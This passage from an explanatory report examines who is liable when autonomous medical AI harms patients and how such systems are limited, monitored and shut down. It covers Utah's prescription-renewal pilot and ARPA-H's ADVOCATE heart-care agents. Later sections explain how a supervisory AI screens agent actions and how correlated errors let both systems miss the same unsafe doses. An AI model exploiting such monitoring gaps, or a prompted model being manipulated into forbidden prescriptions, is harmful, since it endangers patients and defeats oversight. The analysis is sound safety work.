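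Courts could also treat the software like an employee. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, explain that an employer takes on its employee's entire share of the fault, so by analogy a company would take on its AI's share. Existing law does not clearly allow this, because vicarious liability depends on a wrongful act by another person.

Their experiment shows why the allocation of fault matters. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's files. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

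| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In most states, a victim's share of the fault reduces their compensation. For a $1 million injury, the victim would receive up to $900,000 under the first participant's revised division but $750,000 under the second's. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or user. Much of this was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. In 27% of judgments, the victim's or user's share of the fault rose by more than rescaling would explain.

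None of these cases involved a medical decision, but the finding is especially concerning for automated renewals, where the patient is both the user and the victim. A juror might blame the patient for mentioning the swelling only in passing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover full damages from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. In Utah, each defendant normally pays only its own share, so a patient loses the share owed by any company that cannot pay.

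### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law can also block a claim against a device maker. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as such a requirement because it effectively obliges the maker to change its product.

Under Supreme Court rulings, whether a patient can sue a device maker under state law depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared by comparison with an older device. The Court let the case proceed because the FDA had not set specific safety requirements for the pacemaker's design that state law could contradict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had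 reviewed the device itself, and the maker could not change the approved design without permission. The Court blocked claims demanding a different design or label because they would conflict with that approval.

Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking federal rules, for example by departing from the approved design. *Riegel* does not protect a doctor who uses the device carelessly.

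| Product | Route to market | Can a patient bring a state claim over its design? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated external defibrillator | Premarket approval | Usually not |
| UpDoc's insulin adviser | 510(k) clearance | Usually yes |
| IDx-DR eye screening | De Novo classification | Unsettled |
| Doctronic's renewal software | No known FDA authorisation | Yes, as far as this rule is concerned |

Courts have not settled whether federal law preempts state-law injury claims over De Novo devices. The FDA attaches specific controls to each new device type, and these look more like the requirements that preempted state claims in *Riegel*. A federal court in Louisiana accepted that argument in a 2024 case about a Dexcom glucose sensor, but few courts have considered it.

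Doctronic appears to lack authorisation, so it could not use this defence. Patients cannot sue simply because a company broke federal device law, but in some states they could use a violation as evidence of negligence.

If a company obtained premarket approval for software that prescribes on its own, *Riegel* could block a claim about the software's design, and there would be no doctor to sue for malpractice. An injured patient might have no one to sue unless the company had broken the FDA's conditions. Because the strictest federal review could make compensation hardest to get, there is good reason to settle who pays for injuries before approving such a system.

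### Terms of service and insurance

Utah's contract with Doctronic requires the company to protect the state offices that signed it from the cost of any claims arising from the pilot. The contract preserves injured patients' existing remedies but creates no new ones. The company also has a separate agreement with each user.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, pointed out in March 2026 that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harms its products cause, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah's AI office now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and must either insure themselves against it or set aside their own funds. Doctronic's original contract lists neither rule among the company's obligations,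 but the state has amended other parts of the contract and may have added them since.

A court might refuse to enforce the disclaimer. In the influential 1963 case *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court struck down a hospital's requirement that patients give up the right to sue for negligence, reasoning that people who need medical care cannot bargain over such terms. A patient in Utah could make the same argument. The company might reply that a $4 online renewal (the price reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*) is a convenience people can do without, but that reply would be weak if the patient had almost run out of medication and had no doctor.

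Doctronic accepts more liability in its public statements than in its terms. Adam Oskowitz, its co-founder, told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", and the company told Fortune that its malpractice insurance covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. Such coverage is useful because many policies predate clinical AI. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, warned in 2025 that traditional policies may not adequately cover errors to which AI contributes. The physicians named on Doctronic's prescription renewals would be wise to check whether their own policies cover such errors.

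But liability insurance normally pays only when the company is legally liable. If the disclaimer defeated the patient's claim, the insurer would owe nothing. The policy limit also matters more for software than for a doctor, because one software fault can injure many people. As an illustration, if the software missed swelling in 20 patients with claims of $1 million each, a policy with a $5 million limit would cover a quarter of the total. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the insurance arrangement may influence how courts assign responsibility. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not worked out the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

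The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that makers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, takes a similar view, and the company carries malpractice insurance. The maker is best placed to find and correct a fault. It can also spread the cost of injuries across everyone who uses the product, an argument the American judge Roger Traynor made for product liability in 1944.

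A maker cannot reasonably answer for everything a clinic does with its software. If a clinic used IDx-DR on patients outside its approved group, the clinic should be responsible for the result. Makers who bear all the liability may also set their software to escalate too many cases, which would delay treatment. These concerns justify limiting a maker's commitment to accept liability to cases within the approved use, but not a general disclaimer. To protect patients, the commitment has to appear in the company's terms, because a statement to a reporter may not bind the company.

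### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled several of these questions by law. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

| | United States | EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes, including AI and software used over the internet |
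| What must the patient prove against the maker? | Varies by state, but often that a safer design was feasible | A defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence |
| What if the technology is too complex to explain? | The patient can demand internal records but still has to prove the case | A court can order disclosure and, in some cases, presume a defect or causation |
| Can the maker's terms exclude liability for injury? | Sometimes | No |
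| Does a regulator's approval block the claim? | Premarket approval often does | No |

If the patient with swollen lips lived in France and the software had acted alone, they could sue the maker without proving carelessness. They would have to prove that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and its failure to act on a well-known warning sign would be good evidence. The court would presume that the software was defective if the company refused to hand over logs it had been ordered to disclose, or if it had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A company that skipped a required safety assessment could therefore be in a much worse position in Europe than in the United States.

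The maker also remains responsible for defects introduced by its later updates, and for defects it fails to correct with updates needed for safety. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though EU countries may limit this defence. The defence would not help here, since doctors have known for decades that drugs like lisinopril can cause angioedema.

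The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which remains a matter for each country's law. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A German patient injured through a batch approval would still need to show that the doctor or hospital had been careless, usually with the support of a court-appointed medical expert. In the experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians judged the doctor's decisions more leniently than members of the public did.

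## Limits, monitoring and shutdown for systems that act on their own

When no clinician approves each case, other controls have to replace that check. Some apply before the software acts, by limiting what it may do and specifying which cases it must hand over. The others apply afterwards and depend on someone noticing a problem early enough to limit the harm.

### Permitted actions and dose limits

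A system that acts alone needs a fixed list of permitted actions. Utah's pilot of prescription renewals, for example, excludes pain medicines, injectable drugs and stimulants for attention-deficit disorders, according to JD Supra. How well such a list protects patients depends on how it is enforced. If a company only instructs a language model never to renew a stimulant, the model may still renew one by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Separate software that rejects every order for a drug not on the list stops the order before it reaches the pharmacy.

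Separate software can limit doses too. Spironolactone, a heart failure drug, can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A health system that let AI adjust it might set these limits, which are illustrative:

- no daily dose above 50 milligrams
- at least four weeks between increases
- no increase without a potassium test from the past week
- no increase if potassium is above 5.0 millimoles per litre

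A language model that misread the patient's notes could still propose an unnecessary increase, but the patient would get at most one step more, and only if a recent test was normal.

Some developers keep the language model out of treatment decisions, as UpDoc does with insulin doses. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes a similar system for heart disease, in which a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the decisions.

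Limits can block a wrong action, but they don't make a system take a necessary one. A cap on doses, for example, cannot help a patient who needs a higher dose or an ambulance. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The true share of omissions may be lower, because the scoring often counted an action as missing if the model only implied it.

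Refusing to act is not a safe default either, since doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases in the same study. Developers therefore need to require some actions as well as forbid others. For example, a rule could require the system to send any report of facial swelling to a clinician immediately.

### Setting the escalation threshold

Even within its limits, the software has to escalate doubtful cases to a clinician. One method is to score each case for risk and escalate those above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10,000 renewal requests a month, 100 of which it should not approve, and that a clinician needs five minutes for each escalated case.

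| Threshold | Requests escalated | Unsafe requests escalated | Unsafe requests renewed automatically | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Moderate | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 125 |
| Strict | 4,000 | 95 | 5 | 333 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the moderate one prevents 30 wrong automatic renewals and requires 1,000 more reviews, or about 33 per error prevented. Moving from moderate to strict prevents only 15 more errors and requires another 2,500 reviews, or about 167 per error prevented.

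Clinicians will also approve some of the unsafe requests that reach them. If they catch 80% at the moderate threshold, they approve 16 of the 80, and wrong renewals total 36. If the strict threshold gives them so much work that they catch only 60%, they approve 38 of the 95, and the total rises to 43. The strict threshold would then be less safe, and it would also delay 3,905 patients whose requests were safe. A service can avoid some of these errors and delays by using a strict threshold for blood thinners and a lenient one for allergy tablets.

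Wu and colleagues warn that language models cannot reliably signal their own uncertainty, so a risk score based on a model's stated confidence would be a weak basis for escalation. Missing test results, contradictory answers and different decisions on repeated runs are easier to verify.

Research on chest X-rays shows how steep the trade-off can be between catching abnormal X-rays and clearing normal ones. Some radiologists propose that AI should report normal X-rays by itself and leave the rest to people. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems tuned for this task detected more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67% of normal ones. If 29% of X-rays were normal, as in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, such systems would clear between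 81 and 194 of the 290 normal X-rays in every 1,000, and could also wrongly clear up to seven abnormal ones. The second study found that AI could clear half of the normal X-rays at an acceptable threshold, which would cut radiologists' reporting work by 15%.

Utah's results suggest that automation may also save less work than the escalation rate implies. In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January through September, citing company data that journalists obtained from the state. Both figures can be right if many patients gave up or failed an identity check before the software reached a decision. Those patients still needed their medicine, so a service should report what happened to every request.

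### A record of each decision

To review an automated decision properly, a reviewer must know what information the system had at the time. For a lisinopril renewal, the record should include the patient's exact words, the prescription history and test results the software retrieved, the risk score, the decision and the time. It should also identify the versions of the model, its instructions and the rules. It is useful to add a language model's own explanation, though this is a poor substitute for the rest of the record.

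Atman's engine records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation, along with a hazard rating under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Reviewers can use such ratings to find the most dangerous decisions first.

Records also help a company find other patients affected by the same fault. If one patient's throat swells after the software failed to act on a warning sign, the company can search for everyone else who takes lisinopril and mentioned swelling. If an update introduced the fault, the version numbers narrow the search.

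### What 250 cases without serious harm can establish

Companies often release autonomous systems in stages, as in Utah, and reduce human review if the early results are good. The value of those results depends on the number of cases. If p is the true rate of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

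p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest compatible rate | Serious harms that rate would cause in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, even zero. But after 250 cases, the company cannot distinguish a very safe system from one that seriously harms one patient in 100. A single serious harm among 1,250 cases would raise the limit from 0.24% to about 0.38%.

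The calculation also assumes that the early cases resemble the later ones. Since physicians approve every renewal in Utah's first phase, the company should count the renewals that would have caused serious harm if nobody had intervened. It can add the first 250 cases to the next 1,000 only if the software stayed the same. It also needs a separate count for each group of drugs, as Utah now requires.

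Some harms also take months to appear. If a company moves to the next stage the day after its 250th renewal, a patient may not yet have taken a tablet from their renewed 90-day supply.

### Sampling by risk

In the last stage, reviewers see only a sample of cases. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

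The company is much more likely to find errors in a sample if it knows where they tend to occur. Suppose 2,000 of the renewals involve riskier drugs or patients, and these contain eight of the ten errors. The table compares random samples with samples that take 80% of their cases from this group.

| Renewals reviewed | Selection | Chance of missing all ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random | 60% |
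| 500 | 400 higher-risk, 100 others | 16% |
| 1,000 | Random | 35% |
| 1,000 | 800 higher-risk, 200 others | 2% |

Choosing 500 cases for review by risk rather than at random lowers the chance of missing every error from 60% to 16%, assuming that reviewers recognise each error they see. If they recognise only 60% of the errors they see, the chance is 74% with random sampling and 35% with sampling by risk.

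The gain depends on correctly predicting which cases are risky. If all ten errors were among the other 8,000 renewals, the sample of 400 higher-risk renewals and 100 others would have an 88% chance of missing them all. A company therefore needs to keep reviewing some renewals at random to find mistakes it did not expect. It also has to weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate, because each higher-risk case in the sample represents five renewals and each of the others represents 80.

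Random sampling will usually find a persistent fault eventually. If a system makes ten errors a month, a 5% sample has a 79% chance of including at least one within three months, but by then 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

Hospitals check the quality of radiology partly through discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues point out that these checks end when radiologists stop reporting the images, and propose having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has called normal.

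### Detecting changes in patients or performance

A system's performance can get worse even if nobody changes the software, a problem engineers call drift. In radiology, the cause may be a new scanner, a revised protocol or a different mix of patients, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*. A renewal service might drift because a clinic for older people starts recommending it and more of its users then have kidney disease.

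*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time. This shows that good results at launch may not last, though the 91% is not an estimate of how often medical AI degrades. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system that kept an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period.

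Averages can also hide a failure on the questions that matter most. The same review describes a voice system that completed 94% of questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment. A prescription service with that fault could have a good overall completion rate while collecting almost no information about side effects.

Companies can monitor inputs every day, such as patients' ages, missing answers and the share of requests for each drug. A change in inputs is only a warning, because the software may handle the new patients well. Companies also need to check the software's decisions, because performance can fall without any change in inputs, for example when a new guideline makes an old dose inappropriate.

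One method for detecting a gradual change is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists among those that researchers have applied to clinical AI. Suppose physicians review 500 renewals a week and normally disagree with ten. The chart adds up disagreements beyond a small allowance, here set at 12 a week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 12),

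where xₜ is the number of disagreements in week t and the total S starts at zero. The company investigates if the total exceeds 15.

| Week | Disagreements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 |

A common rule raises an alarm when the count for a single week is three standard deviations above normal. Here that would require 20 disagreements, so the rule would not have raised an alarm. The running total raises one in week 5. A lower alarm level would find problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

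### How often hospitals monitor their AI

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it, but many do not monitor all of it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used such tools in 2024. Among the users, 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know. (*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* gives 58.1% as the share that monitored at all, which is probably the figure for all or most models.)

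These answers may overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. Only 51% of those invited responded, and a hospital that checked a model once could give the same answer as one that checked it every day. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff described mostly improvised monitoring methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier their institution had monitored nothing, and that its first rule was to check each tool at least once a year.

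Many hospitals also don't test predictive models on their own patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

Most of these tools only inform clinicians, who can still notice a strange prediction. A yearly check would be much less adequate for software that changes prescriptions by itself. Ten wrong renewals a month could affect 120 patients between checks.

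### Incident reports and delayed harm

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but Nash and colleagues expect them to be insufficient for autonomous X-ray reporting because people typically report few of the incidents involving medical devices. If people report one serious harm in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten harms will produce no report.

An emergency doctor treating a patient with dangerously low sodium may not know that software renewed the diuretic that caused it. Marking prescriptions as AI-issued, as Utah requires, helps only if the doctor sees the marking. A better system would give patients and clinicians one place to report problems, and require the company to investigate serious reports within days and tell the regulator. The company should also search its records for similar cases.

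Reports and sampled reviews are poor at detecting delayed harm. A patient may feel well when a reviewer checks the renewal the next day, but their kidneys may fail slowly over the following months. To find such harms, the company has to link its renewals to later blood tests, hospital admissions and deaths, and compare its users with similar patients whose clinicians renewed the same drugs.

The comparison needs many patients. Suppose 1% of patients are normally admitted to hospital within 90 days for a problem related to their medicine, and the software raises this to 1.3%. Among 1,000 patients in each group, the expected numbers of admissions are 10 and 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 20,000 in each group, they are 200 and 260, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. A small company may never have enough patients of its own, so regulators would need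 to combine data from several services.

### Stopping the system safely

Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on it. Utah's AI office can cancel Doctronic's pilot if the software misses safety benchmarks, according to News From The States, but the original contract set no numerical pass mark, so people could disagree about when to stop.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. Reaching a warning threshold would start an investigation, and the software would be suspended if safety were threatened. After a significant change, the hospital would test the software again before restarting it, and it would keep a plan for returning to an earlier version. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that someone has to be responsible for the monitoring. That person should be able to suspend the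 system without first getting agreement from colleagues whose budget depends on it.

A stop does not have to affect every patient. If the fault concerns one drug, the company can suspend renewals of that drug. If an update caused it, the company can restore the previous version. When nobody knows the cause, stopping all automatic actions is safer.

The harder problem is caring for patients who are in the middle of treatment. An insulin pump can return to its programmed rate, but a prescription service or a heart failure programme has to hand its patients over to clinicians. Suppose software is gradually raising drug doses for 2,000 patients with heart failure when the health system suspends it. For most of them, the safest immediate step is to stay on the current dose and cancel the next increase. But 150 patients had their dose raised in the past week and need a blood test, and some of them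 may then need a lower dose. At ten minutes each, contacting these 150 patients would take 25 hours of clinicians' time.

The health system needs to arrange in advance for staff to take over if the software is suspended, and to keep an up-to-date list of each patient's doses, recent results and next test outside that software. It should also rehearse the handover to check that staff can get the list when the software is unavailable.

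### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is funding an attempt to automate much of this oversight. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the federal health department, runs a programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents for heart disease. The agency chose the programme's teams in September 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*).

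Heart failure is a reasonable place to start because many patients receive too little treatment. They may need four kinds of medicine, which clinicians introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other test results. According to Hodson, only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of these medicines. A wrong adjustment can cause kidney injury or a dangerous heart rhythm, but patients can also die if doses stay too low.

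ARPA-H has divided the work among several organisations:

- UpDoc, Atman Health and Tempus AI are each developing an agent that supports patients with heart failure between visits.
- Stanford University is developing a separate supervisory AI to monitor those agents.
- Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in their hospitals and clinics.
- The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results from outside.

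The agents are meant to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, including writing and changing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. ARPA-H told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred" and that they could choose their own safety methods. UpDoc separates conversation from clinical authority, as it does in its insulin adviser.

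ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out the schedule. Outside evaluation begins in month 9 with synthetic patients. A second evaluation, from month 21, compares the agents with cardiologists using real or simulated patients. ARPA-H can drop teams after either evaluation. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, or by about September 2028. Health systems then spend 15 months comparing patients randomly assigned to an agent with others receiving usual care, and count hospital admissions, deaths and other serious events.

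This order means that the FDA could receive an application before the largest trials have begun. Earlier studies may provide some clinical evidence. Atman, for example, plans to run its system silently alongside ordinary care at one centre. But if the FDA authorised an agent before the randomised results arrived, it would need a firm plan for withdrawing the agent if patients did worse.

The programme aims to keep serious errors below 5% in the first evaluation and below 3% in the second. These targets are for prototypes, not for general use, but a 3% rate would still mean 300 serious errors in 10,000 decisions, so the supervisor would have to stop nearly all of them.

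### Stanford's three-stage supervisor

The supervisor decides whether an agent's action can proceed or should go to a clinician. It keeps audit logs, and if an agent's clinical reasoning deteriorates, it can stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to replace clinicians' approval of each output, and to work for diseases other than heart failure.

Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The stages might work as follows if an agent proposes raising a patient's spironolactone from 25 to 50 milligrams although their potassium is 5.7.

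1. An outlier filter compares the proposal with usual practice. It flags the case because clinicians rarely increase this drug when potassium is so high.
2. A rule-based screen checks it against explicit limits and finds that potassium is above 5.0.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth. It checks each claim behind the proposal against the patient's record and medical guidelines, and gives a reason for each finding that a clinician can inspect.

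Screening every action is practical if the first checks need little computation, but these checks can miss mistakes that look ordinary. If the outlier filter passes only unusual cases to the later stages, a routine increase for a patient who has just stopped eating and drinking might never reach the auditing agent. Sending the agent a random sample of ordinary cases would show how often this happens.

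Speed is another difficulty. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the second evaluation, but in-depth research normally takes longer. Stanford could hold a dose change until the audit finishes, since a delay of several minutes rarely matters in long-term treatment. But a patient with chest pain needs advice immediately, so the fast stages have to be good enough on their own.

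In the second evaluation, the supervisor also has to judge an agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If this means the overall share of correct judgements, the target is too weak. When an agent is seriously wrong in 3% of cases, a supervisor that approves everything is right 97% of the time. A more useful test would measure how many errors the supervisor stops and how many good decisions it lets through. If both figures were 95%, it would stop 285 of 300 serious errors in 10,000 decisions and let 15 through. It would also send 485 good decisions to clinicians, who would have 770 cases to review in total.

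### When two AI systems make the same mistake

Those 15 errors assume that the supervisor is no worse at judging the cases the agent gets wrong. In practice, the two systems may fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the shared error rate is

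p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose an agent would accept 10% of unsafe dose changes as safe, and its supervisor 5%.

| Correlation between their errors | Unsafe changes that both accept, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

In the last row, the agent has accepted every unsafe change that the supervisor would accept, so the agent's judgement adds no protection. The middle rows use correlations from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements. With one method of reading the models' internal states, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Choosing a supervisor from another family made little difference to the actual rate of shared errors, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second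 method, the rate was slightly higher between families. The models' accuracy affected the rate more than whether they came from the same family.

Other studies give reason to doubt that two models will check each other well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

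Wu and colleagues tested treatment decisions, which those experiments did not, and found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than models from one company reviewing their own work. The benefit depended on a strong model being the final reviewer. A health system should therefore choose the most accurate supervisor available and, when two are equally good, prefer the one from a different developer.

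ARPA-H requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately from the agent, partly so that it does not simply agree with the agent. But, like the model that reviews Doctronic's conversations, the supervisor cannot detect what a patient leaves out, such as a new salt substitute that contains potassium.

The outside evaluators can test for this by giving both systems the same faulty record and counting how often neither flags the error. Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that needs no expert answers. Evaluators ask each model separately whether a dose is safe for a patient and whether it is unsafe. If both models answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. But two models that consistently call a dangerous dose safe would pass this check, and detecting that mistake would require a blood test, a clinician with better information or data on what happened to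 the patient.
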